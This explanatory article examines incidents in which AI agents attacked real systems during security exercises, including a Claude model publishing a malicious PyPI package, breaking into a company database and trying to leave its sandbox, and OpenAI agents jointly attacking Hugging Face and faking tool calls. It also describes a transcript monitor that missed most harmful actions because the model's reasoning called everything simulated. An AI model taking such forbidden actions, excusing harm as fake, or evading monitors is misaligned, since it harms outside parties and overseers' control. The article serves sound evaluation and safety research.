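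These results showed that the behaviour was possible, but Anthropic did not learn from the audits that it could become this severe. The company had never run a security exercise that combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Such a combination is easy to miss because there are so many to test. Twenty conditions that might affect a model's behaviour form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and that leaves out any condition nobody has thought of.

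Alignment tests had shown a faint warning sign before the release of Mythos 5. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, and only one practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. The version without this practice did slightly worse on the tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, so the tests were not precise enough to separate a real decline from noise. Employees also found that version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it for release. Anthropic now considers leaving out the practice a mistake.

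The training records also showed that in about one in 4,000 episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it on the grounds that the website or program was fake. These episodes arguably resembled the PyPI incident more closely than the price-fixing did. But the model was right that the websites in training were fake, so anyone reading the records could easily have dismissed the behaviour as harmless.

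### Restarting from the real transcripts

To investigate the causes, Anthropic gave its models the real transcripts up to a chosen action, changed a piece of evidence and let the models continue many times. For longer continuations, another Claude model imitated the outside systems' replies. Like deployment simulation, this method starts from real records, but it focuses on the moments around a known failure.

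A restart has two advantages over an invented dilemma. The situation actually occurred, so nobody can object that it would never happen. Because only the edited evidence changes, a difference in behaviour is a good indication of what the model was responding to.

| Model | Evidence added | Went ahead without it | Went ahead with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | about 45% | about 45% |
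| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a business several years old | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

The figures for Mythos 5 come from the point at which it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. The added signs raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but did not make it less likely to go ahead. It abandoned its original route only when told plainly that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of runs.

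This undermines Anthropic's first explanation, given in July, that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. The company now says it relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Researchers separately showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

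Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that the company was real but assumed that it had permission because it could reach the company's website from the exercise. Proof that the company was real therefore made no difference, while a notice forbidding access stopped most of the attacks. In nearly all of the remaining 23%, the model only read pages or data. The two models' failures had the same mode, an intrusion into a real system, but different mechanisms. A developer who studied only Opus 4.7 might conclude that clear notices would solve the problem, without knowing whether they would have stopped Mythos 5.

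Restarting a model in the middle of an attack may also be poor evidence of whether it would have started the attack. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it could attack, it stopped at once in 90% of restarts if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three turns since reading it. Anthropic suspects that a model tends to continue whatever it has been doing. If so, a restarted model may misbehave partly because the transcript is already full of misbehaviour.

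The internal research model shows that a natural event can also be unrepresentative, because the real incident made it look more cautious than it was. In that incident, it called off its attack when it recognised that the target was a real company. But when Anthropic restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred. If the same flaw in its reasoning governed every decision, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

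Anthropic also restarted newer models from the older models' transcripts. The table shows how often each model declined to go ahead on its next turn.

| | Mythos 5's transcript | Internal model's transcript | Opus 4.7's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that made the transcript | about 23% | near 0% | about 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | near 0% | about 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | about 85% | about 75% | about 82% |

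The newer models mostly did better, but the comparison favours them. Anthropic chose each restarting point because a particular model had gone wrong there, and OpenAI chose its Challenging Prompts in a similar way. This selection doesn't explain Opus 5's results as easily. Opus 5 never went ahead from Mythos 5's transcript but almost always did from the internal model's, so a test based on only one of these incidents would have been badly misleading about it.

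### Building a replica from scratch

A fairer test lets each model make its own choices from the beginning. Anthropic built three such scenarios with its internal version of Petri, a tool that generates artificial conversations in which an AI auditor simulates the model's surroundings.

One test is a capture-the-flag task on a simulated internet, where the only solution lies outside the permitted systems. Another gives the model ordinary programming jobs that it can't finish without probing or breaking the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment it works in. The last is a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. The table shows how often each model took at least one severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task, which Anthropic ran 150 times. Such actions include planting a malicious package, deceiving a person and breaking into an outside system.

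| Model | Severe harm in capture the flag | Tried to leave the sandbox | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The capture-the-flag replica clearly reproduced something about Mythos 5, which was by far the worst model in that scenario and also took most of the unauthorised actions at AISI. This agreement is encouraging because AISI's runs took place on the real internet. But the replica is a poor guide to Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in four runs. In the replica, Opus 4.7 did severe harm less often than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the models that Anthropic presents as improvements. The replica may not include the kind of mistake that Opus 4.7 made.

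Anthropic's figures don't support its description of Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models in all the replicas. Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than Mythos 5 did, and no production model attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic advises against reading much into the exact order of the models, because the results depend on how the automated auditor works.

The zeros on the Hugging Face replica may be weak evidence about other kinds of failure. Mythos 5 never carried out the attack in that replica, yet it had already broken into a real company's database. The replica includes a message board with notes from other agents, but it lacks the hundreds of agents that recruited one another over several days in July, which may have mattered. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the real attack quickly joined in.

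One model did attack the simulated Hugging Face, in 38% of runs. It was a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in a way that encouraged reward hacking. This is good evidence that such training can make a model willing to carry out this kind of attack. It does not establish that OpenAI's agents became willing for the same reason, and Anthropic has not confirmed that reward hacking caused its own incidents.

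### A simulation cannot reproduce a mistake about reality

Whenever Mythos 5 did severe harm in the capture-the-flag replica, it wrote that something about the situation was fake. In 76% of those runs, it seemed to treat the whole environment as a simulation. In the other 24%, it treated the systems as real but the people or organisations it met as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only when they wrote that the environment was simulated.

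As Anthropic points out, the models that thought the replicas were fake were right, which creates a problem beyond the replicas' lack of realism. In the PyPI incident, the model treated real systems as fake. When a model reaches the same conclusion in a replica, a tester can't easily tell whether it reasoned badly or noticed a real sign that the system was fake. Anthropic's example of such a sign is messages that are supposed to come from people but read as if an AI wrote them. Only testing on the real internet would remove the problem completely, and that would put outsiders at risk again. The restarts avoid part of the problem because most of the evidence in those transcripts came from real systems.

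Models seem to behave worse here when they believe they are in a simulation, whereas in the blackmail experiments a model that recognised a test tended to behave better. The 82% is therefore probably higher than the rate for a model convinced it was dealing with real systems. The auditor also raises the rate by actively trying to draw out bad behaviour.

Even an accurate failure rate for this scenario would not give a natural failure rate, because Anthropic doesn't know how often tasks in real use are both impossible and unclear about what is permitted. Developers could measure that from their own records. An agent with a broken tool, a missing file or a vague instruction may be in a similar position, and the sandbox scenarios suggest that the problem also occurs outside security work.

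### Damage and remedies

A replica can show what a model tries to do, but not how much damage would follow. Anthropic believes that the 15 machines that installed the malicious package all belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to check them. PyPI removed the package within an hour. If ordinary programmers had installed it first, the same actions by the model could have done far more harm. Simulated victims would not help estimate the damage, because it depended on who happened to download the package.

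Remedies are easier to test, because developers can try some safeguards directly on the real transcripts. Anthropic did this for the first three incidents and found that the filters in its released products would have blocked all three. Its programming product, Claude Code, has a filter that checks an agent's actions before they happen. That filter would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's.

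The most useful result was the failure of an AI monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A developer who tested the monitor on invented attacks in which the model openly stated its bad intentions could easily have missed this weakness. But three incidents from similar exercises are a small sample, and a safeguard that catches all of them may miss an attack that looks different.

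The evidence for a change in training is less direct. Anthropic gave one copy of a half-trained Mythos 5 more practice at respecting limits and accepting failure. That copy averaged about 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This suggests that the extra practice works, but Anthropic measured the effect with 12 artificial scenarios it built to draw out biased reasoning. Anthropic has also made the three replicas a standard part of testing before release. If developers start to train models on similar scenarios, a good score will mean less, as happened with the blackmail test.

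Most of the detailed evidence about these incidents comes from Anthropic itself, though it has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis. METR has agreed to carry out an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that, since October, METR has been able to publish its findings on incidents at the company without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. Two other pieces of METR's work on Anthropic are separate from that investigation. One is the review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they based only on Anthropic's own report. The other is a November study of Anthropic's research, the subject of The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its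 own development?*

### The next kind of failure

If Anthropic had discovered the Opus 4.6 intrusion in January and built a replica of it straight away, it might have prevented one of the three later intrusions. The obvious remedy would have been a working command for giving up. That would probably have helped with the internal research model, which, when restarted from the point where it lost its target, always abandoned the task within a few turns if it had permission to do so. There is less reason to think the command would have stopped Opus 4.7, which believed it had found a legitimate target, or Mythos 5, which kept pursuing its plan.

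An exact copy of the Claude incidents would have revealed even less about the Hugging Face incident, because the tester would have had no reason to include a second agent. In every Claude incident, one model worked alone and did not try to hide its actions. OpenAI's agents divided up the work, and some took risks with their own tasks to gain information for the group. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained tool calls the agents had faked, though only in small experiments.

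Anthropic is now extending its tests to runs of thousands of turns, impossible tasks and groups of agents. These changes make sense, but each responds to a failure that has already happened. The company accepts that nobody yet knows how to build tests that reliably find every failure before release. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes a failure that testing before release might miss. A model could behave well at first, adopt a harmful goal in some rare situation during use, and pass it on to other copies through shared files or messages. Tests of only the original model might find nothing wrong.

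A model that improves overall can also develop a new problem. GPT-6 Astra triggered fewer serious warnings than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's simulated tasks, but Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that Astra triggered warnings about searching for login details more often. Agents had used login details to get into outside systems in both the Claude and the Hugging Face intrusions, so a developer who looked only at the total would have missed an important change.
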